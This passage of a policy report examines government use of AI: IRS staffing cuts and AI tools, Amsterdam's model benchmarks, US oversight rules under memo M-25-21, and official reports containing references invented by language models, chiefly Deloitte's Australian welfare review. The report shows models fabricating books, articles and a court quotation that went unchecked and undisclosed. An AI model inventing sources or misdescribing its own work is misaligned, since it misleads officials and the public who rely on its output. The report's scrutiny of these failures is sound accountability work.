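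Each of those summaries might look fair on its own, and the difference appears only when someone compares pairs, so correcting drafts one at a time will not remove it. A council could run the same swap on a few hundred old files before buying a tool, and again when the vendor changes the model. Rickman tested models directly rather than the products councils buy, so his results do not show how common the problem is in those products.

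Research with a large Canadian child-welfare agency suggests that caseworkers need more than help writing notes faster. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could use case notes to track a family's progress. Each family has a service plan with long-term objectives, such as parents resolving conflicts in a healthy way, and shorter-term activities, such as learning to control anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to find notes relevant to these goals and a separate program to group the notes by topic. They ran both on local computers because the notes are sensitive.

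The tools could signal progress in a case or a departure from the plan, which might help a caseworker notice that nobody had followed up on a goal. They failed to detect developments that required a trained social worker's judgment, which is where practitioners most wanted help. For example, a father may attend every anger-management class while his children remain afraid of him, and a search for mentions of the class would count this as progress. Moon and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace caseworkers' decisions.

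### What a small authority can check

Specialist staff are the hardest resource for a small authority to get. Seattle can create a post for an AI officer, but a town with a few IT staff probably cannot. Everett has instead started weekly training for a group of employees from different departments, whom colleagues will ask first for help. These employees may be good at spotting bad answers about parks or planning because they know the work, but they are less likely to find a security weakness or a pattern that appears only across hundreds of files.

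Everett's IT director said that the government version of Copilot runs on servers in the United States and has safeguards that ChatGPT lacks. But Microsoft warns users that Copilot can make mistakes and recommends against using it for "high stakes" matters with legal or regulatory implications, which include much of a city's work. OPB reports that Copilot comes at no extra cost with the Microsoft 365 package that most local governments already have. This saves money, but it also means that cities skip the step where they would normally write down their requirements and ask competing vendors for test results.

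Governments can share written rules much more easily than staff. Everett based its policy on a template from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American cities that work together on AI. The small city of Cortez, Colorado, built an eight-page policy from those of Boulder County, San Jose, Boston, Seattle and Washington state, according to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*. The policy requires employees to keep the prompts they use to generate material for their work, which would have preserved Lund's conversations in Bellingham. Cortez still needs someone to read the prompts and check the results.

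Cities can also share tests, as Amsterdam has done. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the city compared more than 30 language models on tasks in Dutch. A board of nine city experts helped choose what to measure, and the researchers interviewed 18 people involved in selecting models and surveyed 429 users of the city's own chatbot. The measures chosen were factual accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. Honesty means whether a model acknowledges that it cannot or should not answer. The experts added it after deciding they could accept a model failing to answer if it was open about its limits.

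No model was best on every measure. Higher quality came with higher cost and energy use, while bias had little connection with either. Models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at indicating when they lacked an answer. For a chatbot like MyCity, a city might therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model that declines to answer more often.

Staff told the researchers they could not interpret ordinary benchmark scores and would be tempted to pick whichever model scored highest. Amsterdam therefore published a simple online table that rates models' factual accuracy and honesty from one to five, along with the code for its tests. Any Dutch town can use the table without hiring a researcher, though someone has to keep adding new models.

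The ratings do not show whether a model will answer correctly from a town's own web pages. Amsterdam's experts wanted a test of this kind, using the city's data, but the six measures in the first version did not include one. It would be the most useful test for a small authority to run, and cities could share much of the work. Everett and Bellingham are subject to the same state laws on wages and tenancies, so their lawyers could write one set of questions with agreed answers for every city in Washington, and each city would only have to add questions about its own rules.

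## Staff cuts and AI at the US Internal Revenue Service

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, including many of the people who could test AI tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI would help make up for the lost staff. The IRS is a good test of the claim that AI lets governments employ fewer people, because two watchdogs publish detailed figures on the agency: the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) and the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers with problems.

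### How 31,000 people left

FedScoop reports that the IRS had roughly 103,000 employees in early 2025 and 77,428 by May. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. The agency hired around 2,000 people in that time, so the workforce shrank by 28% overall.

About 21,600 of those who left took deferred resignation, agreeing to resign but keeping their pay and benefits for months, usually until the end of September 2025. Another 1,622 accepted a lump sum of up to $25,000. The remaining 8,000 or so resigned, retired or lost their jobs in other ways.

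Some of these resignations were not fully voluntary. In February and March 2025 the IRS sent termination notices to 7,315 probationary employees. After court challenges it reinstated those it still employed, but by then 4,419 had resigned or taken an offer. It also tried to lay off about 1,600 other people, first in April and again during the autumn government shutdown, but court orders cancelled both rounds. Replacing people was difficult because, as GAO notes, the IRS was under an indefinite hiring freeze and a government-wide limit of one hire for every four departures.

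The resignation offer at the IRS removed whoever accepted it, whereas an agency replacing work with software would normally cut the posts whose tasks the software can do. Among IRS employees aged 55 or over, 40% left, and they took a lot of experience with them. The only real allowance for the type of work was that some filing-season staff had to stay until the end of June 2025.

| Group | Share who left by January 2026 |
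|---|---|
| Whole agency | 30% |
| Revenue agents, who audit people and businesses | 33% |
| Tax examiners, who review and process returns | 32% |
| Information technology (IT) department | 29% |
| Senior executives | 46% |

The IRS also moved 1,143 IT employees to another part of the agency, so the IT department lost 42% of its staff in total. Taxpayer Services, which answers the phones and processes returns, lost 11,330 people.

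### What officials expected from AI

In May 2025 Bessent told a House committee that "smarter IT, through this AI boom" would improve tax collection, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The IRS had spent about $450 million the year before on processing paper, with nearly 6,500 full-time staff, and he intended to save hundreds of millions of dollars by automating this work (Reuters' *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025)).

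His own department was less confident about phone service. In its budget proposal for fiscal 2026, it said that the IRS needed more than 11,000 call-centre hires just to "maintain" its level of service, as Federal News Network's *Nearly 25% of IRS tech workers are gone* (2025) points out.

Frank Bisignano, whom the administration named as the agency's first chief executive in October 2025, has said that the IRS often fails to benefit from technology "because someone isn't willing to let go of those two people" (Jacob Bogage, *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*). In March 2026 he told lawmakers that the workforce of around 75,000 was the right size, although no empirical assessment had confirmed this (Government Executive, 2026). He added that he had never seen a document justifying the larger workforce under President Biden either.

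The Biden administration had expanded the IRS with money that Congress later largely withdrew, and TIGTA considers the reduced headcount "consistent with historical staffing", according to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*. If the agency had more people than it needed before the cuts, it could have managed with fewer whether or not it used AI.

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the IRS proposes a further net cut of nearly 4,000 staff, but acknowledges that without modernisation it "would be unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount" (Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026)).

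### Tools that arrived after the departures

Some automation came before the cuts. By June 2025 the IRS had 11 voice bots and two chatbots answering taxpayers' questions, and GAO reports that their use grew from over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025. Bots of this kind often choose from prepared answers, so they may not have been language models, but they are still the software most likely to have taken over work before people left. However, the Treasury asked for its 11,000 call-centre hires after the bots had handled those sessions, so it evidently did not think they could replace the staff.

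The agency had 126 active AI uses of all kinds in June 2025, and 77 of them were still in development. Several were tools to read the agency's decades-old code, explain it and draft a modern replacement, a task that language models do well. The cuts slowed this work. In January 2025 the Chief Technology Officer's AI team was supporting 11 projects, including tools that write code. By May half the team had left, two staffing contracts had lapsed, and the officer had paused or suspended support for ten of the projects.

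After the staff cuts, in August 2025, the Treasury's chief information officer told all IT units to build approved AI tools into their work immediately. In November, with its workforce already down by a quarter, the IRS began introducing Agentforce, a system of AI agents made by Salesforce, in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Office of Appeals and the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the system would summarise cases and search records, and that Salesforce said the agents could not make final decisions or pay out money. These offices mostly handle legal work and disputes, so the tool could do little for the call centres and processing units that had lost the most people.

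The Treasury's January 2026 AI inventory listed 61 publicly disclosed uses at the IRS. FedScoop found that the deployed tools included one that answers employees' questions, a generative AI program for IT help-desk tickets and a coding assistant for software tests. An AI agent for routing scanned mail, which might have helped with Bessent's paper problem, was not yet in use. A search of the list for "collections" and "enforcement" returned no results.

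The staff left first, and the main tools came later or were still in development, so the order of events does not support the idea that language models replaced the people who left. Rob Fitzpatrick, a senior lawyer at the IRS who supports the new tools, told Axios that the layoffs were probably due to factors other than AI. In November 2026 an IRS executive told staff that about 1,400 IT jobs were lost because "DOGE wanted to downsize" the technology workforce, according to *‘A team without a game plan.’ IRS staff displaced from their jobs* (Heckman, 2026).

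### The 2026 filing season

In June 2025 the National Taxpayer Advocate (2025) warned that staff cuts could jeopardise the 2026 filing season without better technology. Fatima Hussein of the Associated Press reported a later warning from the inspector general's office that efforts to offset the losses might not pay off in time for it.

The filing season went well for most people. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns and issued more than 90 million refunds. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), wrote that the agency "performed better than expected in most respects" and named its technology as a main reason.

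Taxpayers who needed to speak to someone fared worse than the year before:

| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 50.2 million | 48.1 million |
| Calls answered by staff | 12.4 million | 9.9 million |
| Share answered by staff | 25% | 21% |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |

The 2025 filing season is a reasonable baseline because the cuts barely affected it. TIGTA found that the IRS had exempted critical filing-season jobs, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*.

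Some taxpayers received much worse service than the averages suggest. People who could not pay their tax bill and called to arrange instalments waited 45 minutes on average, and staff answered only 31% of their calls. On the line for people whose returns the IRS had frozen over suspected identity theft, staff answered 19% of calls. More than a million taxpayers waited longer than the normal processing time for their refunds, about five and a half weeks on average. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases, though these delays began years before the staff cuts.

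Backlogs also partly predate the staff cuts. About 148,000 amended returns, which people file to correct an earlier return, were waiting in December 2019, compared with 569,000 in December 2024 and 590,000 in December 2025 (TIGTA, 2026). This backlog almost quadrupled in the five years before the cuts, then grew by 4% in the year of the cuts. During the filing season the IRS closed about 200,000 amended returns, and the head of Taxpayer Services said the backlog for individuals was in "pretty good shape" (Bloomberg Law's *IRS Closes Thousands of Amended Returns, Reducing Huge Backlog* (2026)).

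The overall queue of returns still grew, from 1.9 million at the start of the filing season to 2.4 million by the end of February. FedScoop reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) attributed the increase to staff shortages and the late arrival of processing technology.

These figures measure volume and delay, not how often phone representatives gave the right answer or examiners made the right correction. There is some reason to worry about accuracy because, according to Schilling of Bloomberg Government, hundreds of new workers were undertrained when the season began.

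### Rehiring and reassignment

The IRS started to refill posts within months. It offered 1,262 people who had taken deferred resignation a chance to return, and 422 had returned by January 2026. It also filled 2,287 posts in Taxpayer Services between September and January, 590 of them with existing IRS employees.

That was not enough, so in February 2026 the IRS ordered 1,173 employees from other units to work in Taxpayer Services for 120 days, and later kept most of them there for another 120. TIGTA found that 639 of them held grades usually reserved for senior, supervisory or highly specialised staff. Many kept their old pay while working as contact representatives, a job several grades lower.

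An internal memo from late February said that "ongoing staffing shortages put the 2026 Filing Season at risk", and the agency won special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly (NOTUS, *The IRS Cut Staff. Now It’s Rushing to Hire Thousands*, 2026). Around the same time, Bisignano was telling Congress that he had enough employees. By October the IRS had made more than 4,000 hires that year, but its headcount was mostly unchanged (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026), presumably because other employees were still leaving.

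After the cuts, the IRS needed emergency powers to hire clerks and examiners. This is probably the best evidence that AI did not make up for the lost staff, at least in processing and phone work.

### Why the results cannot isolate AI

In April 2026 Bisignano told senators that technology had produced "less people and better results", as FedScoop's *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats* (2026) reports. The filing season did rely on technology, but most of it was not new. Taxpayers filed about 98% of returns electronically, and ordinary software can process a simple electronic return without a language model or a person reading it. People also checked the progress of their refunds online about 346 million times, which doesn't require a language model either.

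The fall in phone service is equally weak evidence that AI failed. Staff answered 20% fewer calls, and the number of customer service representatives had fallen by 22% during 2025 before some late rehiring (Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*). The similar size of these falls doesn't show that AI made no difference to how much each representative could do, because the IRS had deliberately lowered its target for its main phone lines so that the same employees could process more paper. Collins had recommended this, and she says it helped many taxpayers whose letters might otherwise have gone unanswered for much longer.

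The numbers also leave out what happened on the about 38 million calls in 2026 that did not reach a person. Some callers got what they needed from an automated message and others gave up, and a count of bot sessions does not separate the two. Bisignano also replaced the agency's older phone measures in January 2026, which makes its figures harder to compare with earlier years.

At the same time, the agency had to implement more than 100 tax law changes, phase out most paper refund cheques and recover from a government shutdown. It also relied on compulsory overtime and borrowed staff. Any of these could have affected waiting times more than a case-summary tool in three offices.

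Enforcement results are also unclear. Bessent said that recoveries had risen by 12% to nearly $41 billion, and credited technology that prompts taxpayers to fix likely errors before an audit begins (Thomson Reuters). But FedScoop reports that data the Reuters news agency obtained through a freedom-of-information request showed a 5% fall in enforcement revenue. The two figures may cover different kinds of revenue. Even a real increase would not show that the agency can manage with a third fewer revenue agents, because audits can take years and some of the money will have come from cases that departed staff had started.

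A trial that gave a tool to randomly chosen teams would avoid most of these problems, but the IRS does not appear to have published one.

### A British target for job cuts

Britain has also linked AI to a smaller workforce. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said that the government would cut its running costs by 15% by the end of the decade. She was confident that about 10,000 civil service jobs, around 2% of the total, could go, and she expected technology, including AI, to take on some of the work.

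Reeves announced the target before the government had published the results of its Copilot trial, and the self-reported savings from that trial do not show that the cuts are possible. British officials said Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, nearly 6% of a working day, and the target looks modest by comparison. But even if the savings are real, they are spread across thousands of people. A department can abolish a post only if it reorganises the work to eliminate a whole job, and no published evaluation has shown that Copilot made this possible. The British cuts may still be possible for other reasons, such as dropping work that nobody needs.

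### Fewer reviewers and more to review

Staff cuts remove people who could have spotted mistakes in AI output. They also leave the remaining staff with more work, and therefore a stronger reason to rely on the AI.

A tax examiner who handles ten cases in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If three in ten examiners leave and the number of cases stays the same, those who remain have about 34 minutes per case. A summary tool that saves 14 minutes of reading per case would appear to replace the missing examiners fully, but the remaining staff would keep up only if they spent none of that time checking the summaries against the files.

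The IRS lost staff at every stage of checking its AI systems and their results. About a third of revenue agents and tax examiners, who know what a correct result looks like, had left by January 2026. The research unit that supports much of the agency's AI lost 63 employees who worked on AI, most of whom had helped design, develop or oversee projects. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors. The procurement office, which would press a vendor for test results or enforce a contract, lost over 40%. GAO warned that the agency could deploy AI without the resources to make sure it was used responsibly.

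The agency's list of AI uses grew from 126 in June 2025 to 225 in December, while far fewer people were overseeing it. ExecutiveGov (2026) gives these counts and reports that TIGTA later found gaps in the risk documents for some of the uses. The increase overstates how many tools were new, because the IRS had often been slow to list existing ones and asked its units to update their entries in August.

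Staff losses can also make AI less useful. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also give the IRS less information about which returns were wrong, which it needs to train and correct such models. These are mostly older scoring systems, but the IRS also needs expert staff to check a language model that summarises tax files, because they have to work through some of the files themselves to judge whether the summaries are good.

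### Whether automation can free experts

The counterargument is that automating routine work should give experts more time for difficult cases, including time to check a model's output. This is sound in principle, and parts of the IRS's record support it. Online accounts and refund trackers save people from having to call. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season*, the agency also digitised over 750,000 more paper returns than in the previous season. This should reduce the amount of typing staff have to do.

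When the IRS staffed its phones heavily in earlier years, employees spent more than a million hours a year waiting for calls. Managers lowered the phone target, which let some of them deal with letters and unresolved cases instead. This change did not involve AI, but it shows that moving people from routine work to harder cases can help taxpayers.

However, the agency has to keep its experts and give them the harder work. In 2026 the IRS did nearly the opposite, sending hundreds of senior and specialised employees to answer phones and process returns. Fitzpatrick's office may be a better test. He wants the government's tax lawyers to use AI to compete with large law firms, and a lawyer who gets a case summary in minutes could spend more time checking it and preparing the argument. Neither the IRS nor Salesforce appears to have published evidence of whether this is happening.

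Automation can also create work for people. The agency's filters held up more than 14 million returns for review in the 2026 season. Many of these delays were probably justified, since the filters exist to catch fraud and errors. But if a filter wrongly flags a return for identity theft, the taxpayer has to prove who they are before the agency can send the refund, and staff answered fewer than one in five calls to the phone line for doing this.

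## Official reports with invented references

Since 2025, reporters and academics have found references to non-existent books, articles and court rulings in official reports from Australia, the United States, Canada and Norway. Anyone can look up whether a book exists, whereas judging a model's summary of a tax file requires knowledge of tax law. The Australian case is the best documented, because two government departments released their correspondence with the consultants who wrote the report.

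### A review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of rules and software that automatically penalises job seekers who fail to meet requirements such as applying for jobs. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000 to check whether the software matched the law and the department's policy. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, described system defects and a lack of "traceability" between the framework and the legislation behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*.

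Deloitte described three uses of language models in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The first, which DEWR had approved, was to analyse the software's code with ChatGPT on the department's own cloud service. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". For the citations, the team supplied its source list, the draft citations and an instruction to complete them according to a style guide.

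Asking a model to complete citations is risky because, if a draft gives only an author and a year, the model can invent a plausible title, publisher and page range. Ordinary reference software would leave the gaps blank.

Six footnotes in the report cited a book about the welfare agency Centrelink that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, never wrote. Each footnote gave a different page range. The report also misrepresented *Amato*, the 2019 federal court case over a debt raised under Robodebt. It misspelled Justice Davies's name as "Davis" and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs. The case number it gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

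### The checks before publication

Deloitte said that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. On 1 July, three days before the final report, a DEWR official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes, according to documents released by DEWR (2025). The citations of Crawford's supposed book had no links, so checking links could not catch them, but searching for the title would have.

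Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the book after the report came out. He told the Associated Press that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", as Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. He considered the false quotation more serious than the false books because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was complying with the law.

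DEWR learned of the errors from a journalist. Its secretary, Natalie James, told senators that "my people should not be checking a third-party provider's footnotes", according to The Nightly's *Disgraced CFMEU boss Zach Smith set to keep government-run industry forum slot*. A department that pays A$440,000 for expert work should be able to rely on it, but one of her officials was already testing links, and searching for the cited titles too would have taken a few more hours.

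### Deloitte's explanations and corrections

The Australian Financial Review put its first questions to DEWR and Deloitte on 22 August 2025. Deloitte proposed to answer that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and assured DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the court quotation. The first corrections Deloitte offered were odd:

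| Source in the report | Deloitte's first replacement |
|---|---|
| Crawford's non-existent book on Centrelink, in six footnotes | The same chapter co-written by Crawford in all six, without page numbers |
| A second non-existent book by Crawford | A book on executive power that she co-edited |
| A non-existent article by Carolyn Adams on social security | Her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, plus another author pair's article on regulation |
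| A wrongly titled article by Terry Carney | An article by Carney in the same issue of the same journal |

If the authors had taken their claims from real sources and only got the formatting wrong, they could have restored the originals. The change for Carney looks like that kind of repair, but the others look more like a search for something suitable to cite. Rudge made a similar argument about the published correction. He found that it replaced single invented references with five or more real ones, and took this to mean that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

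Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that AI had caused the errors and that DEWR had been informed of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed the second point in a letter released by DEWR (2025), writing that "at no point" had Deloitte told the department that AI was responsible. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and it did.

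AI use in this case is therefore admitted, but the corrected report, released on 3 October, disclosed only the use of an approved tool to analyse code, not the use of AI on the citations. The omission misled at least one reporter, Jacobs, whose article *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* attributed the false references to the code analysis.

By then, DEWR's staff had checked each footnote and failed to find about a dozen of the works cited. They still missed some errors, marking as accurate an article that Deloitte's two documents placed in two different journals, and a report by the "Zealand Productivity Commission". Deloitte said it had used no AI in its review for the corrected version, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. It cut the reference list from 141 works to 127 and removed the invented quotation.

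Deloitte and DEWR kept every recommendation. Rudge said that nobody could trust the recommendations, given how Deloitte had produced the report. That probably goes too far, because the findings about the software also drew on its code, interviews and internal documents, which do not depend on the invented references. But the public cannot see most of that evidence. The published sources were the easiest part of the report for outsiders to check, and many of them failed that check.

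In October Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). By December the partner responsible was leaving, and the Department of Finance had written to ask every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year about its work (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025)). The department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

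### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) found that seven of the commission's sources did not appear to exist. One researcher confirmed that she had not written the study attributed to her. The report also misinterpreted some real studies, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025).

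The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced all seven references within hours. Five of the replacements were completely different sources, and NOTUS said it was not immediately clear whether all the new ones supported the report's claims. The New York Times then found two more non-existent papers. *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, in the medical journal BMJ, reports that officials recorded their first changes but not later ones.

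The White House declined to say whether anyone had used AI, but there is strong evidence that someone did. Many of the citations contained the tag "oaicite", which ChatGPT can leave in links to its sources. Officials later removed the tags. The tags indicate that someone used ChatGPT to find or format references, but not whether it wrote any of the report's argument.

### Canada, Norway and a second Australian case

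In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools. CBC, the public broadcaster, found at least 15 references to sources that did not appear to exist. One was a film called *Schoolyard Games*, which matches a made-up example in a university's guide to writing citations. A language model could have reproduced the example from its training text, or a person could have copied it by mistake. When the errors were found, AI use was inferred but not confirmed.

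In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, found false citations in a health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the same province. The firm admitted using AI for a small number of the citations but denied that AI had written the report. Premier Tony Wakeham called the mistakes unacceptable, and Medicine Hat News (2025) reported in December that the province was reviewing how its staff and consultants used AI.

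In Norway, the municipality of Tromsø used a report with invented research to support a plan to close schools. In March 2025, local journalists could not find 11 of the report's 18 sources, and the municipality admitted that staff had used AI. This was arguably the most dangerous of the cases, because elected councillors were about to rely on the research for a decision affecting particular children.

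The clearest case from 2026 is in Western Australia, where Deloitte had written a report on merging three universities. The state suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months and demanded a full refund of the A$166,000 fee, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The account attributes the mistakes to AI but reports no admission by Deloitte and does not specify whether they included invented references. Officials said the errors did not change the modelling or the main findings. The state's response was much tougher than that of the federal government, which had recovered less than a quarter of its fee for a report with similar problems.

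### What an invented reference reveals

An invented reference is useful evidence because it is so easy to detect. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies* reports that the NOTUS journalists spent five days checking all 522 citations in the health report. If two people worked full time, they spent about nine minutes on each citation, and they also found broken links and misused studies. At that pace, one person could have checked the 141 works in Deloitte's reference list in under three days.

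If a report cites a book that does not exist, almost certainly nobody tried to find the book before publication. Other published errors are harder to interpret, since even a careful reviewer might not notice that a summary of an asylum interview leaves out a police visit. Checking that a real source supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists, so an office that skipped the easier check probably skipped the harder one too, although reviewers sometimes concentrate on the argument and leave the footnotes to someone else.

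The known cases cannot show how common the problem is. Nobody has counted the official reports that governments have prepared with language models, and the faulty ones came to light mostly because attentive people read them. Rudge recognised a false title in his own field, and the national press was paying attention to the American report. A technical report on drainage might have as many invented references and never be read by anyone who knows the literature.

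False references do not prove that a report's conclusion is wrong. Some of the bad citations in the American report concerned children's screen time, and screens may well harm children even if a particular study does not exist. A list of real references does not prove a report is good either, because current models can search the web and are more likely to cite real pages, which they can still misdescribe. As the tools improve, invented references will probably become rarer, and their absence will be weaker evidence that anyone checked the report.

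### New terms for consultants

Australia had some suitable contract terms before Deloitte delivered its report. The government published model clauses on suppliers' use of AI on 17 March 2025, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*, but using them was optional. DEWR had signed its contract three months earlier, though it had a chance to add such terms when it varied the order in June.

The government has since required consultants on two of its main supplier panels to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The plan, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Trust*, also includes contract clauses that will make consultants fully responsible for what they deliver. New templates from the Department of Finance let an agency refuse or consent to AI use. If it consents, the consultant must use only approved systems, check the quality of the output and keep detailed records.

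Canada's federal procurement department now also requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* says only that buyers "may wish to" ask for such a declaration.

Disclosure alone would not have prevented the Australian errors. Deloitte had discussed its planned use of AI with DEWR and obtained consent for the code analysis. The errors came from an extra use at the very end, which the team did not mention. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, points out in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* that clients can hardly tell whether an individual consultant is quietly using a language model. The Australian record-keeping clause is more useful because it would help investigators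 afterwards, but a consultant who hides the use of a tool may not record it either.

A contract could instead require consultants to supply a link to, or a copy of, every source they cite. This would work whether or not they had used AI, and it would let the agency check sources much faster. The agency could then look up a random sample. If a dozen of the 141 works in Deloitte's list were invented, a sample of 20 would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one, and checking it would have taken roughly three hours. In the American report, where reporters found nine non-existent papers among 522 citations, a sample of 20 would have had only about a 30% chance of including one, so a report with that many sources needs a full check.

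## What oversight the rules required and what auditors found

The main US federal rules on government use of AI are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum of 3 April usually known as M-25-21. It replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration and applies to all executive agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on risk.

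### How a use becomes high-impact

The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, privacy, health or safety, or their access to things like housing, jobs and critical government services. The definition also covers critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

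M-25-21 lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include hiring and firing, fraud detection, benefits decisions, risk assessments of asylum seekers and other foreign nationals, and translation that directly informs a decision. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

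The memo does not define "principal basis". It is unclear, for example, whether a model's summary counts when an official reads only the summary before refusing a benefits claim. The Biden-era rules, as Brookings notes, applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and that wording covers a summary more clearly.

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, has since clarified when a use counts as high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* describes guidance under which a tool that summarises job applications is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. If officials just approve the output, the use is high-impact.

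This is a good test because it depends on what officials actually do. But an agency has to classify a tool before it knows how staff will use it, and their habits may change when they get busy. If the agency classifies a tool as lower-risk because officials read the full record, it also no longer has to do the monitoring that could reveal they have stopped reading it.

Agencies have interpreted "high-impact" very differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the high-impact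 category, compared with 23% at DHS and 59% at Veterans Affairs (VA). At the DHS rate, HHS would have had about 100. Some of the difference must come from the agencies' work, since VA runs hospitals, but a lot of HHS's work also affects people's health and safety.

### Tests, appeals and exemptions

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use, two of them before deployment. It must test the tool in a way that reflects real-world results. If the vendor will not share the model, the agency must at least send the tool queries and examine the answers. It must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

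The other five are monitoring, training for the people who use the tool, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Several are qualified by phrases such as "where feasible" or "when appropriate". Oversight only has to be "suitable for high-impact use cases", and the memo sets no maximum error rate or minimum share of outputs that a person must check. An agency where officials spend two minutes on each draft could therefore claim to comply.

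None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI in their case. People can appeal a refusal without knowing that AI was used, but they are less likely to ask whether a summary left out part of their evidence. GAO (2026) found that OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges experts had identified.

Agencies can avoid some or all of these requirements in three ways. They can decide that a use is not high-impact. They can run the use as a pilot, if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. Or the chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

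The chief AI officer's job also includes promoting AI across the agency. An official who knows the tools well can judge them better, but combining the roles leaves the main internal check with someone who is supposed to increase adoption. DHS has gone further. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its own AI directive, including bans on particular uses, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

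Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the seven practices, and they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. OMB can ask for the documents, but the memo does not provide for outside inspections or fines. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit cannot sue just because the agency skipped an impact assessment. They would need another legal claim, as the humanities grantees had.

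### Which earlier cases the definition covers

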